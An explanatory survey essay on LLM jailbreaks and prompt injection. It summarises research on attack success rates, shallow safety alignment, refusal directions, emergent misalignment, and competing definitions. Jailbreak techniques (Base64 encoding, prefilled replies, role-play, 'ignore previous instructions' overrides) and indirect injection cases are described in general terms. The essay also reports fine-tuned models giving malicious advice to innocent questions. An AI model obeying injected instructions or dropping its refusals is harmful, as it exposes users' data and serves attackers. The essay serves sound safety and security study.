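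They also compared automated judges with human labels. A judge made up of several cooperating language models came within 0.34 percentage points of the success rate based on human labels. Llama Guard, a single classifier, was off by 8.33 points but ran 47 times faster.

Hong and colleagues' later tests include more recent models. They used 100 harmful requests, half of which models tended to answer anyway, so the rates don't describe ordinary use. These are the results for six of the models under the 16 black-box attacks:

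| Model | Plain request | Average of 16 attacks | Strongest attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0% | 4.7% | 41.8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 3.0% | 9.2% | 36.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 1.0% | 11.0% | 68.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 12.0% | 38.9% | 94.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 20.0% | 49.2% | 91.0% |
| Ministral 8B | 55.2% | 24.8% | 71.0% |

A security researcher would mostly ignore the averages, because an attacker can choose the attack that works best. By that standard, even GPT-5.2 had a serious weakness. Ministral gave fewer harmful answers to attacks than to plain requests, often because it couldn't interpret the disguised requests.

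### Has the field become a contest?

Some security researchers doubt that the stream of new attacks is worthwhile. In *Do not write that jailbreak paper*, a 2025 post in the blog track of the conference ICLR, Rando complains that jailbreaks have become "a new sort of ImageNet competition". Research teams competed for years to improve their accuracy on ImageNet, a collection of labelled pictures. Rando considers refusal a security feature and jailbreaks a tool for evaluating it. The first jailbreaks showed that the feature fails when the input changes, and another fictional scenario that raises the success rate by five percent adds nothing to that finding.

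Rando compares jailbreaks to buffer overflows, in which an attacker gives a program more data than it has room for, overwriting other parts of its memory. After a well-known article explained the technique, the important later work found new ways to exploit the flaw or built defences against it. Researchers didn't publish hundreds of variations on the technique. Rando would like jailbreak researchers to break systems that are supposed to be robust, discover new kinds of weakness, or study new kinds of product, such as agents.

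The two surveys give this complaint some support. Xu and colleagues list 34 attacks but only 20 defences. Hong and colleagues found no stable ranking of attack types. One type appeared to lead by 2.3 percentage points on the hosted models, but trailed by 1.7 points when they left out a single method. A small improvement on a leaderboard therefore probably means very little.

According to Rando, colleagues have replied that researchers are bad at judging the importance of their own papers, so reviewers should share that job. They add that incremental work brings people into the field and builds knowledge that may eventually lead to a breakthrough, and that the work may be helping already, since systems are becoming more robust in practice. Rando largely agrees about incremental work, but thinks the same people could achieve more on other problems. Rando attributes most of the improvement in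 robustness to closed products with many layers, and points out that people have broken all of them in some way.

Another argument for continuing is that old attacks sometimes work on new models. The attack that succeeded 41.8% of the time on GPT-5.2 dates from 2023, and nobody could have known it would still work without running it again. This is a good reason to maintain shared tests, but it only weakly supports publishing another role-play jailbreak, because researchers can rerun old attacks without inventing new ones.

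### The useless answer as an exploit

A security researcher would record a vulnerability if a user disguised a harmful request and got past a refusal, even if the answer was fluent but useless. Software engineers likewise don't wait for proof that an attacker could steal data before fixing a flaw that lets the attacker crash a program.

The reply may not give the user a working exploit. By Xu and colleagues' definition, the jailbreak failed because the reply doesn't fulfil the intent of the request. Shen and colleagues would count a reply as successful only if it answered the question rather than merely describing the topic. They believed this ensured that successful answers could cause harm, but a detailed set of wrong instructions might well pass their test.

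The researcher would next test whether the disguise also works on requests where the model has the necessary knowledge. If it does, the earlier answer was useless only because of the question chosen. The researcher would also want to know how many attempts it took, whether the company could have noticed, and whether other people could repeat the method. These findings would help the researcher judge how severe the flaw is and decide how quickly to tell the developer.

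### What a threat model leaves out

Some failures have no attacker, as when someone asks a question in Yoruba and gets an answer that the model would have refused in English. Security testing can miss these failures because nobody can test every attacker, and a collection of clever jailbreaks may contain nothing that resembles an ordinary question in Yoruba. In principle, a model that withstood every attacker with a chat window would also withstand such accidents, since the Yoruba speaker has no more access than the weakest attacker.

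Defences can also make a model less useful. On the hosted models in Hong and colleagues' tests, a simple output filter cut average attack success from 26.5% to 2.7%, but it also reduced accuracy on harmless multiple-choice questions by 60.6 percentage points. The filter would rate highly under a threat model that describes only attackers, although almost no one would want to use the product. Good security studies therefore measure usefulness too, as both surveys do, but they have to add that measure separately because the threat model doesn't include it.

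Developers need to test for both accidents and deliberate attacks. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026), a survey of AI systems that predict how their surroundings will change, warns against treating evidence of how a system handles random corruption as evidence of how it would handle an adaptive attacker.

A more serious limitation is that the threat model doesn't explain why a model fails. It specifies only who can make the model fail and with what resources. Shen and colleagues left the causes of the filters' failures to future work. Xu and colleagues looked inside a model and found that, for most attacks, successful and failed prompts differed most in the final layers. That indicates where monitoring might help, but doesn't explain how the attacks produce those differences. Hong and colleagues sort attacks by the weakness each one seems to exploit, but acknowledge that these labels don't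 establish causes.

A developer can often block an attack without understanding it, as companies routinely do with malicious software, but this is risky. The November 2023 version of GPT-3.5, for example, refused to add one and one when it detected an old jailbreak, but failed to detect the same jailbreak with a few words changed. It also answered about 41% of the forbidden questions when people asked them without a jailbreak.

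## Why do alignment researchers treat jailbreaks as evidence about training?

Alignment researchers study why a model fails, which a threat model does not explain. If a model refuses a harmful request but answers it when it is reworded, the model learned something narrower from its training than the developer intended, and the jailbreak is a clue to what it learned.

### Competing objectives and mismatched generalisation

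In *Jailbroken*, Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023) proposed two explanations for why jailbreaks work, and researchers still use both. One is competing objectives. Developers train a chat model to predict text, follow instructions and avoid harm, and a jailbreak can set these goals against each other. For example, some jailbreaks tell the model to begin its reply with a cheerful opening. The instruction looks harmless, so the model follows it. In ordinary text, a refusal would very rarely follow such an opening, so the model goes on to answer.

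They tested this on 32 harmful requests taken or adapted from OpenAI's and Anthropic's red teaming. The technique worked on 22% of them against GPT-4. When they replaced the cheerful opening with a plain greeting, the figure fell to 6%. The difference is only seven requests against two, but a second technique gave a similar result. Instructions that ruled out the usual phrases of a refusal worked on 25% of the requests, while the opposite instructions never worked.

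The other explanation is mismatched generalisation. Pre-training covers far more kinds of text than safety training does, so a model picks up abilities that safety training does not cover. GPT-4 had learned to read Base64, a standard way of encoding data as letters and digits, and it gave harmful answers to 34% of the requests in an attack that used this encoding. The less capable GPT-3.5 Turbo did so for only 3%, mainly because it could not understand the text. The past-tense failures described earlier also look like mismatched generalisation, since adding the missing examples to the training data stopped the failures.

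Wei and colleagues found that combinations of simple techniques worked best, with one achieving a 94% success rate on GPT-4. For each of the 32 requests, at least one of 28 attacks worked on GPT-4 and at least one worked on Claude v1.3. Claude resisted all the role-play attacks, probably because Anthropic had trained it against them, but other attacks still worked.

All these models are obsolete, but Wei and colleagues also made an argument meant to apply to later ones. They argued that making models bigger will not resolve a conflict between training objectives, because the conflict comes from what training rewards. Bigger models also gain new abilities, and safety training has to cover each of them. Safeguards therefore need to be about as sophisticated as the model they protect. For instance, a filter that cannot decode an encoding will not detect a harmful request written in it. The three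 researchers acknowledged that their evidence was indirect, since they could not examine how OpenAI and Anthropic had trained the models.

Other papers have extended the scheme. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (Peláez-González, Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues, 2025) adds a third cause, lack of robustness, for harmful topics that safety training covered, but with too few examples. This seems to be a milder form of mismatched generalisation. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) combines jailbreak techniques that a model resists individually, on the theory that its safety training did not cover the combination.

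Mismatched generalisation risks explaining too much, because whenever a new wording works, a researcher can say afterwards that safety training must have missed it. The explanation is more convincing when it predicts a failure in advance, or when adding examples to safety training fixes one.

### How deep does the training go?

Wei and colleagues inferred a more specific explanation from the Base64 experiment, which is that whether a model refuses depends partly on what it has already written. Encoding only the request worked 9% of the time and asking only for an encoded answer worked 6%, but doing both worked 34%.

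Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, turned this into something measurable. (Qi also led the comparison of safety and security discussed in the first section.) They call safety alignment shallow if it mainly changes the first few tokens of a reply. To measure its depth, they took a harmful request x and a harmful answer y, and compared how two versions of a model would continue the answer at each position k:

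D_KL(π_aligned ‖ π_base) = Σ_v π_aligned(v | x, y_<k) · log [ π_aligned(v | x, y_<k) / π_base(v | x, y_<k) ]

Here π_base is the model after pre-training only, π_aligned is the model after safety training, y_<k is the part of the answer before position k, and the sum runs over every possible next token v. The result, called the KL divergence, is zero when both versions make the same prediction and grows as their predictions differ more.

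"Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep" compared safety-trained versions of Llama-2 7B and Gemma 7B with their base models on harmful answers to 330 requests. Each pair's next-token predictions differed much more for the first few tokens than for later ones. Once a harmful answer was under way, the safety-trained model continued it much as the base model would have.

Training can reduce the probability of a harmful answer to almost nothing by making only its first token very unlikely, because the probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the ones before. The remaining tokens can stay as likely as they were, given that first token. Ordinary training does little to correct this. People who write example replies do not start explaining how to commit a burglary and then refuse halfway through. In reinforcement learning,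 a model that has learned to open with a refusal rarely starts a harmful answer, so it is rarely penalised for continuing one.

Qi and colleagues also showed that a few opening words can make a model look safe. The Llama-2 base model, which had no safety training, gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the requests, but to only 2.1% when they started its replies with an apologetic refusal. They also fine-tuned the safety-trained chat version on 100 harmful examples. Six training steps raised its rate of harmful answers from 1.5% to 87.9%, and the largest changes were again in the first few tokens.

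If shallowness causes jailbreaks, deeper training should prevent some. Qi and colleagues wrote 256 training examples in which a reply starts as a harmful answer and then breaks off into a refusal. The new training minimised

w · E[ −log π(r | x, h_≤k) ] + (1 − w) · E[ −log π(y′ | x′) ]

where r is the refusal, h_≤k is the first k tokens of the harmful answer, and x′ and y′ are ordinary requests and replies, included to keep the model useful. The weight w was 0.2. In half the cases k was zero, which gives a normal refusal, and in the rest it was anywhere from 1 to 100. These are the attack success rates before and after:

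| Attack on Llama-2 7B Chat | Original | Retrained |
|---|---|---|
| Reply begun with 5 harmful tokens | 42.1% | 2.8% |
| Reply begun with 40 harmful tokens | 57.0% | 4.5% |
| Machine-made string added to the request | 36.5% | 18.4% |
| Repeated sampling with varied settings | 54.9% | 11.3% |

The retrained model lost very little general quality. It did best against the attack that its new training imitated. The success rate of machine-made strings only halved, which suggests that shallowness explains only part of their effect. Fine-tuning on harmful data still worked as an attack. A separate remedy, which limits how far fine-tuning can change the first five tokens, cut the success of one such attack from 88.9% to 4.6%. But it only helps when the developer controls the fine-tuning, because someone who has downloaded the model can leave it out.

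### What researchers see inside the model

Interpretability researchers study a model's internal activity rather than its replies. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) examined 13 open chat models with up to 72 billion parameters. They found that refusal in each model depended on one direction, a pattern in this activity. Strengthening it made the models refuse harmless requests, and one model warned that yoga could be dangerous. Suppressing it made the models answer harmful requests while keeping most of their other abilities.

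Later studies found that refusal is more complicated. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) compares 11 sets of refusals and finds a different direction for each, though pushing a model along any of them produces much the same trade-off between refusing too little and too much. *Minionese* (2026), a study of safety across languages, describes work by Zhao and colleagues that separates a model's recognition of harm from its refusal. A jailbreak can suppress the refusal while the model still recognizes the request as harmful.

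The location of refusal within the network is also complicated. *Localizing Safety Alignment* (2026) transplanted weights from safety-trained models into counterparts without safety training. A few blocks in the middle of the network accounted for much of the refusal behaviour, but transplanting more blocks sometimes made the model refuse less.

It is still unclear whether different jailbreaks work in the same way. In *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?*, Kirch, Weisser and colleagues (2024) built a dataset of 10,800 jailbreak attempts using 35 methods. They then trained probes, small classifiers that read a model's internal activity, to predict from the prompt alone whether an attempt would succeed. On familiar types of attack, the probes were right at least 70% of the time on all five models and more than 80% on three. On a type of attack left out of their training, average accuracy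 was mostly below 70%, and many probes did worse than guessing.

Kirch and colleagues conclude that different jailbreaks exploit different features of the prompt. This is compatible with Arditi and colleagues' finding, because many inputs could weaken the same refusal mechanism. Probes can also fail on new attacks because they learned the peculiarities of old ones, so the failure Kirch and colleagues observed is weaker evidence for separate mechanisms than success would have been for a shared one. Still, developers cannot rely on a detector trained on known jailbreaks to recognise new kinds.

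### Is safety training still shallow?

Qi and colleagues studied small models from 2023 and 2024, but many researchers in 2026 still take shallow alignment as their starting point, and some have tried to explain it. *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (Lyu, Cai and colleagues, 2026) attributes it to language models' tendency to continue as they began. Even a base model can finish a refusal once the refusal has started. The model therefore learns little from the later words of a training example, and training mostly changes how it predicts the early ones.

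They prove a version of this. If the base model gives each later token of a reply a probability above 1 − ε, then at the start of training the gradient of its predictions for those tokens is smaller than C√(2ε), where C is a constant. This gradient determines how much training can change the predictions, so when ε is close to zero, they barely change. But the probabilities they cite to support this assumption are around 0.5. At that value the bound is C, which no longer guarantees any reduction. The theorem therefore describes an idealised case, though the tendency it describes is plausible.

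Lyu and colleagues also found that depth is only part of the problem, because a short harmful passage placed well into a refusal could make the rest of the reply harmful. They recommend training models to recover from harmful text at any point in a reply.

Two other studies suggest that shallowness is avoidable and comes from how developers train models. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) trained three models in stages and found that this suppressed unsafe text between the 20th and 100th tokens of unsafe replies 2.7 times as strongly as standard training did. *ShallowDefend* (2026) still has the model decide early, but trains it to write an assessment of the request before it replies. Most of the difference from the untrained model then falls in that assessment rather than in the opening words of a refusal.

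*Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) also gives evidence against the simplest version of the account, in which safety exists only in the first few words. It finds that a model's internal signs of recognising harm become clearer as a harmful answer goes on. Researchers could hardly detect these signs at ordinary words, but could detect them easily when they inserted the marker that opens the assistant's turn. So the model has the information it would need to stop, but often continues anyway. The connection between recognising harm and acting on it seems to be the shallow part.

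Safety training methods also differ in how well they prevent jailbreaks and how often they make a model refuse harmless requests. Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026), in *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, trained three base models with three methods each, matching the data as closely as the methods allowed. On Gemma-2 9B, with a method that learns from pairs of better and worse replies, only 3.4% of a large set of jailbreaks succeeded, but the model also refused 31.6% of harmless requests that looked suspicious. A method that adds written reasoning about whether a request is safe cut those mistaken refusals to 0.8%, but 38.6% of the jailbreaks succeeded. No method produced refusals that were spread across many parts of the model and still easy to correct without reducing general ability.

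*EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey, concludes from work of this kind that refusal seems to be fairly modular in the models researchers have examined, but that this does not show that safety as a whole is a filter added at the end. This seems about right, because the evidence for shallow refusal is strong in open models with up to about ten billion parameters, but there is much less of it for the largest commercial models, whose weights outside researchers cannot inspect.

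### A proof that jailbreaks always exist?

Some people cite a theorem to argue that no amount of training can prevent jailbreaks. It comes from Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*. They give every sentence a score from −1 to +1 for some behaviour, such as agreeableness, and make three assumptions about the model's probability distribution P:

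- P is a mixture, P = αP₋ + (1 − α)P₊, of a badly behaved part P₋ and a well-behaved part P₊, and α is greater than zero.
- After any prompt at all, the average score of P₋ is at most γ, which is a negative number.
- P₋ and P₊ stay distinguishable. On text that P₋ produces, their predictions for the next sentence differ by an average KL divergence of more than β, however long the text is.

Then for any ε > 0, there is a prompt of (1/β)(log 1/α + log 1/ε + log 4) sentences after which the whole model's average score is below γ + ε.

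The proof treats the prompt as evidence about which part of the mixture is producing the text. Each sentence typical of P₋ raises the log-odds of P₋ by at least β on average, until P₋ outweighs P₊, however rare it was at first. Wolf and colleagues estimated that log 1/α is between 18 and 30 for Llama models, and β between 5 and 20. If log 1/α is 20, the bad part makes up about two billionths of the mixture. With β = 10 and ε = 0.1, the formula then gives a prompt length of (20 + 2.3 + 1.4)/10, or about 2.4 sentences. Training that made the bad part a thousand times rarer would lengthen the required prompt by only 0.7 of a sentence.

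This result is striking, but it shows less than people sometimes claim. It treats the model as a mixture of P₋ and P₊, and nobody can separate a real model into those two parts. Wolf and colleagues used a model fine-tuned to behave badly as a stand-in for P₋, and found that a Llama-2 chat model drifted towards it after about three sentences. The theorem doesn't apply if training removes a behaviour completely, so that α is zero. It also covers only a model with fixed weights, and doesn't account for classifiers around the model or methods that adjust its internal activity as it runs.

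The theorem is also about behaviour rather than knowledge. The experiments made a model disagreeable or hostile to immigration, which takes no expertise. If P₋ cannot describe a working weapon, no prompt that brings out P₋ will produce a description of one. Even when a prompt exists, an attacker may not be able to find it easily.

### Jailbroken and misaligned models

A jailbroken model does something harmful because a user asks for it, while a misaligned model does harmful things without being asked. Betley and colleagues tested whether these are degrees of the same problem, as people often treat them. They first reported the experiment in 2025 as "Emergent Misalignment", and a later version appeared in *Nature* as *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (Betley, Warncke and colleagues, 2026).

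"Emergent Misalignment" (Betley et al., 2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks in which the assistant supplied code with security flaws and did not mention them. The new model gave misaligned answers to 20% of a set of unrelated questions, for example by advising a bored user to experiment with old medicines. The original GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers. For comparison, the study jailbroke other copies by fine-tuning them to stop refusing harmful requests, whereas most jailbreaks are prompts and leave the weights unchanged. These copies complied with harmful requests but did not show the same broad misbehaviour. The models trained on flawed code usually still refused openly harmful requests, but gave malicious answers to some innocent ones.

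A third group of models was trained on the same flawed code, but in these examples the user had asked for the flaws, perhaps for a class. Those models did not become broadly misaligned either. Betley and colleagues suggest that the intention apparent from the training examples matters more than the code itself.

The contrast may be less sharp than these results imply. A comment on the LessWrong post *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* points out that the 20% comes from questions the researchers had selected, and says that on questions they had fixed in advance, the flawed-code model gave misaligned answers 5.7% of the time and the jailbroken one 5.2%. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) reproduced the effect in GPT-4o but found it far from universal in 12 open models.

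The difference in refusals is harder to dismiss, because one kind of model refused harmful requests and the other did not. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) therefore reports refusal separately from eight kinds of misaligned behaviour. A test that measures only refusal would pass a model that refuses to help someone build a bomb but gives a parent dangerous medical advice.

### Values or a product rule?

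Alignment researchers hope to give models something like values, meaning dispositions that persist across very different situations. A refusal could come from such a disposition, or the model could be more like a cashier who follows a shop's rule against selling alcohol after ten without having any view on drinking.

Most of the evidence better fits the view that refusal is a product rule. Researchers can suppress refusal in an open model without much effect on anything else. A model can internally represent a request as harmful and still answer it. Jailbroken copies of GPT-4o seemed to behave decently when requests were harmless, and the copies trained on flawed code kept refusing harmful requests while behaving badly elsewhere. If refusal and good behaviour in general came from the same disposition, they should have failed together more often.

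But a model may still represent the reasons for a rule somewhere else even if the rule is easy to remove, as the work on recognising harm suggests. The evidence also comes mostly from models whose developers trained refusal as a habit, using examples of polite refusals. Nguyen and colleagues found that training on reasons produced a different internal mechanism from the other two methods in all three of their models. A model that had learned why some requests are dangerous might refuse more consistently, although training on reasons was not the best method for stopping jailbreaks in their tests.

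Some developers keep dangerous knowledge out of the model so that jailbreaks can't extract it. *Beyond Safe Data* (2026) argues for more safety work during pre-training, partly because later training changes the model only shallowly.

A jailbreak cannot bring out knowledge that a model never acquired, so keeping harmful knowledge out of a model offers protection even when the model fails to refuse. This is especially attractive for models that anyone can download and retrain. It would help less when causing harm requires only a general skill, such as programming, that the developer wants the model to keep.

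### The useless answer as evidence

Wei and colleagues would count the first section's example, a fluent but useless answer to a disguised request, as a successful jailbreak. They were studying how refusal fails, so they checked only whether a reply was on topic and deliberately did not score its quality. An alignment researcher would agree that the safety training had failed to carry over to the new wording, but would not conclude that the model was misaligned, since it only did what the user asked.

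The researcher could also test whether the model lacked the knowledge or was confused by the disguise. If the weights are available, one way is to give the plain request to a copy of the model that no longer refuses. If the copy answers well, the disguise made the original answer worse, and a better disguise might be dangerous. If the copy answers just as badly, the model probably lacks the knowledge.

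An alignment researcher would be reluctant to dismiss a jailbreak even if the model didn't know enough to give a harmful answer. Encoded requests didn't work on GPT-3.5 Turbo because it couldn't read them, but GPT-4 could. If a developer uses the same refusal training on the next model, the same jailbreak may work on a model that does know the answer.

### Does it matter who the attacker is?

A security researcher could object that much of this evidence assumes a rare kind of attacker. Writing the start of a model's reply requires either the model's weights or a service that allows it, and suppressing refusal inside the model requires the weights. Someone with only a chat window can do neither. A company may also run classifiers and ban persistent attackers, so its product could be reasonably safe even if the training is shallow. The measurements of depth also leave out the resources an attack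 takes and what the attacker gains.

These criticisms are fair when someone takes a laboratory success rate as an estimate of danger. But alignment researchers often use their access to a model to study the effects of its training. For example, they can start a reply with harmful words to find out what the training changed beyond the first sentence. This test is useful whether or not customers can start a reply the same way.

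The results can also help against ordinary attackers. Qi and colleagues' retraining targeted one weakness and reduced the success of three kinds of attack, including one that only samples replies repeatedly. Blocking each prompt as it appears, as OpenAI seems to have done with GPT-3.5 in 2023, leaves the weakness it exploits in place. When people run a model on their own computers, the developer can't rely on outside classifiers or bans, so most of the protection comes from training.

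The security researcher is still right about priorities. A company deciding this week whether to shut down a feature needs to know how many people can use the jailbreak and what they would get from it. A graph of divergence by token will not help much with that decision, but it is more useful to the people training the next model.

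## Is prompt injection a kind of jailbreak?

Prompt injection is an attack in which an application's model treats untrusted text as instructions. Some researchers use the term as a synonym for jailbreaking, some treat jailbreaking as one form of it, and others consider them different attacks that sometimes overlap. The choice of definition affects which attacks a benchmark includes and which defence a company buys.

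### How prompt injection got its name

In September 2022, Riley Goodside asked GPT-3 to translate some text into French, but GPT-3 instead followed an instruction in the text to ignore its directions and print a taunt. A day later, the programmer Simon Willison (2022) named the attack in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*, by analogy with SQL injection, an older attack on databases. An insecure website builds a database command by joining its own code to whatever a visitor types, so a visitor who types code instead of a name may be able to delete the records. Developers were building GPT-3 applications in much the same way, by joining their instructions to a user's text.

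Database programmers prevent SQL injection by sending code and data separately. Willison hoped language models might one day accept them separately too, but added in April 2023 that this looked extremely difficult, if not impossible, with current designs. A model receives commands and data as one sequence of text and must distinguish between them. *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* (2026) calls the resulting failure "instruction-boundary confusion".

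Early academic papers often ignored the distinction between prompt injection and jailbreaking. Rao and colleagues illustrate "a jailbreaking pipeline" with the same translation trick that Willison had called prompt injection. This fits their broad definition of a jailbreak, which doesn't require harm.

Treating prompt injection as a synonym for jailbreak works less well in *Jailbreak Paradox*, where Rao and colleagues use their narrower definition, which requires a malicious response. A footnote still calls prompt injection "an alternative term for jailbreak" and cites a competition in which larger models were worse at resisting it. But the models in that competition only had to repeat text without obeying commands inside it, so the result is weak evidence that larger models are easier to jailbreak by the paper's definition.

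In March 2024, Willison was seeing the terms confused so often that he wrote a post titled *Prompt injection and jailbreaking are not the same thing*. He argued that jailbreaking attacks the safety filters built into a model, while prompt injection attacks an application and requires that the application join trusted and untrusted text. He also thought injection was far more dangerous, because the most common harm from a jailbreak was an embarrassing screenshot, while an attacker might use injection to make an email assistant hand over its owner's password resets. Models have since become much better at helping with cyberattacks, so his comparison of the dangers is more dated than his definitions.

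Sander Schulhoff (2024), in *Prompt Injection VS Jailbreaking*, says he classed jailbreaking as a subset of prompt injection until a discussion on X changed his mind. Willison found most people harder to convince. In *My Lethal Trifecta talk at the Bay Area AI Security Meetup* (2025), he blamed the name, because people who had never heard of SQL injection guessed that prompt injection meant putting a bad prompt into a chatbot, which describes jailbreaking fairly well.

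### When the user is the victim

Goodside was both the attacker and the user. In *Not what you've signed up for*, Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) showed that the attacker can be someone else. Many applications read web pages, emails or files, so anyone who can write to those sources can get text to the model. In what they named indirect prompt injection, an attacker leaves instructions where an application is likely to find them. The victim is a user who only asks an ordinary question. When the user asks it, the application adds the planted text to the model's input, and the model may act on it with whatever tools the application provides.

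Greshake and colleagues demonstrated such attacks on Bing Chat, Microsoft's search assistant, and on test applications built with GPT-4. Text on a web page could influence the assistant even when the person reading the page could not see that text. The researchers describe attacks that steal personal data, distort a summary, hide a source, insert an undisclosed advertisement or spread by email from one assistant to the next.

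Many prompt injection attacks break no safety policy. For example, an email assistant routinely forwards messages, and an injected request to forward one is a problem only because it comes from a stranger. Even a model with good refusal training may therefore comply.

Prompt injection also doesn't require an attacker. Willison's software documentation included an example that told a model to pretend to be a witty gerbil. When someone else built a chatbot that searched this documentation and asked it about the meaning of life, the chatbot answered as a gerbil.

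*PIAtlas* (Damianakis and Psounis, 2026), a survey of prompt injection, cites a scan of 1.2 billion web addresses that found more than 12,000 deliberate injections, or about one per 100,000 addresses. It also describes an attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot that could steal data without the victim clicking on anything.

Greshake and colleagues also use "prompt injection" for a user's attempts to get around content restrictions, so they do not separate the term from "jailbreak."

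### Where official definitions draw the line

OWASP, a non-profit that publishes widely used lists of software risks, puts prompt injection first on its list for language models. According to Real Python, the entry, LLM01:2025, classes jailbreaking as "a form of prompt injection" in which the attacker's input causes the model to disregard its safety protocols. SC Media reports that OWASP's definition of prompt injection covers any user prompt that changes a model's behaviour or output in unintended ways. Under this definition, almost every jailbreak typed into a chat window is also a prompt injection.

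MITRE, a US non-profit that does research for the government, gives the two attacks separate entries in ATLAS, its catalogue of attacks on AI systems. The *LLM Jailbreak* entry covers getting a model to "ignore, circumvent, or override" its safety behaviour or guardrails. An attacker can do this with a prompt or by altering the model's weights. Altering weights requires no prompt, so under this definition jailbreaking can't be just a kind of prompt injection. But the first common strategy the entry lists is telling the model to ignore its earlier instructions, which is the classic prompt injection.

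In January 2024 Willison complained that NIST's taxonomy of attacks on machine learning misclassified jailbreaking as a subset of prompt injection. The 2025 edition instead places jailbreaks under "direct prompting attacks", which come from the system's main user, and defines prompt injection as an attack that combines untrusted input with a more trusted party's prompt. Read strictly, these definitions leave no obvious place for a jailbreak hidden in a web page.

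Maple and colleagues, writing for MLCommons, treat jailbreaks as prompt manipulation "concerned with safety-policy evasion". Their benchmark excludes attempts to extract a system prompt and agents that use tools. A model could therefore resist every attack in the benchmark and still be easy to hijack through instructions in an email.

Other researchers have looked for a principle that separates jailbreaks from prompt injections. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) distinguishes the two attacks by the adversary's objective, which for a jailbreak is prohibited content. But an attacker can also use an injection to obtain prohibited content. Damianakis and Psounis handle this better by defining a jailbreak by its goal and an injection by how it works. On their account, the two overlap but "neither contains the other".

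In *The Promptware Kill Chain*, Brodt, Feldman and colleagues (2026) treat prompt injection and jailbreaking as consecutive stages of an attack. Injection gets the attacker's text into the model's input, and jailbreaking then removes any restrictions that still block the attack. They count rules in an application's system prompt among these restrictions, so they classify some of what Willison calls injection as jailbreaking.

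### Three cases

Suppose someone asks a model with no system prompt for a dangerous recipe, puts the request inside a sentimental story, and gets an answer. This is a pure jailbreak because only the safety training has failed. There was no application to hijack and no other person's instruction to override.

Willison describes a 2025 demonstration by the company Invariant Labs that is close to a pure injection. The researchers posted a message on a public GitHub project asking for more recognition for the project's author. An assistant with access to the author's private projects read the message and published a summary of them, including plans for a move to South America. A model would not normally refuse to write about an author. The part of the message closest to a jailbreak was its claim that the author didn't care about privacy.

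The third case was an injection, but the same attack would now probably require a jailbreak too. In September 2022 a recruitment company released a Twitter bot, built on GPT-3, that replied to posts about remote work. A user told it to drop its instructions and threaten the president, and it did. GPT-3 had little refusal training, so overriding the bot's instructions was enough. A current model would probably refuse to write the threat even if it had abandoned the bot's task.

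Four of the definitions would label these cases as follows:

| Case | Rao and colleagues | OWASP | Brodt and colleagues | Damianakis and Psounis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Story told to a model with no system prompt | Either term | Injection | Injection, then jailbreak | Jailbreak |
| Message planted on GitHub | Either term | Injection | Injection | Injection |
| Twitter bot on a current model | Either term | Injection | Injection, then jailbreak | Both |

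### What goes wrong when people count them together

Suppose a product stops 98% of jailbreaks but only 60% of injections. In a test with 900 jailbreaks and 100 injections, 18 + 40 = 58 attacks would succeed, a rate of 5.8%. With the proportions reversed, 2 + 360 = 362 would succeed, or 36.2%. The overall rate depends so much on the mix of attacks that a buyer couldn't learn much about the product from either figure.

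Differences in how researchers collect attacks further distort pooled success rates. Damianakis and Psounis merged 20 public datasets into a collection of 444,498 attack instructions. They left out benchmarks containing only harmful requests, because those have no trusted instruction to override. Some of the collection comes from competitions that released every distinct entry, including failures, and in two of these only about 2% of entries achieved their goal. Jailbreak studies often report success rates for attacks already selected because they worked. An average of the two kinds of rate would mostly reflect how researchers gathered their data.

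Researchers also disagree about when an injection has succeeded. Brodt and colleagues consider the injection stage complete once the attacker's text reaches the model's input, even if the model then ignores it. Damianakis and Psounis count a success only if the model does what the attacker wanted. This is often easy to check, for example by seeing whether the assistant forwarded an email, while judging whether a jailbroken answer is harmful takes much more work.

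The confusion can also lead a company to buy the wrong defence. Willison warns that a detector trained on jailbreaks might block the sentimental story about a recipe but let through a polite request to forward the latest sales figures. That request looks like ordinary office work, and only someone who knows the application can tell that it shouldn't come from an incoming email.

Injection also has remedies that do little against jailbreaks. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two*, which Willison discusses, recommends that an unsupervised agent have no more than two of three properties: it processes untrusted input, it can reach sensitive systems or data, and it can change things or communicate externally. Cutting off an agent's access to private files limits what an attacker can steal with a planted email, but it doesn't hinder a user who wants the model to explain how to make a poison. Training the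 model to refuse questions about poisons, in turn, doesn't protect private files.

Separate figures for jailbreaks and prompt injection are more useful than a combined one, because a low jailbreak rate doesn't make successful prompt injections any less worrying. In a prompt injection test that Anthropic published in 2025, Claude Opus 4 alone prevented 71% of attacks, and additional safeguards raised this to 89%. Willison considered one success in ten still very bad.

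### The case for one term

The two attacks can reasonably be treated as one problem, because developers of language models now rank the sources of text by authority, and both attacks violate that ranking. Damianakis and Psounis summarize several companies' documents, which put the model developer's safety rules first, followed by system prompts, the user's messages, and finally web pages and tool outputs, which have no authority. Text from a lower level should not override a higher one. Jailbreaks override the safety rules at the top, while injections override instructions further down. Hong and colleagues' definition of a jailbreak includes violations of this hierarchy, which would make many injections a kind of jailbreak. OWASP instead classifies jailbreaks as a kind of injection.

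The boundary can also depend on an engineering choice that users can't see. To keep an image generator from producing certain pictures, a company can train the model to refuse them or write a rule into the system prompt. Willison cites ChatGPT's image generator as a product with many such written rules. By his definition, getting around a written rule is an injection and getting around a trained refusal is a jailbreak, even if the user types the same words and receives the same picture.

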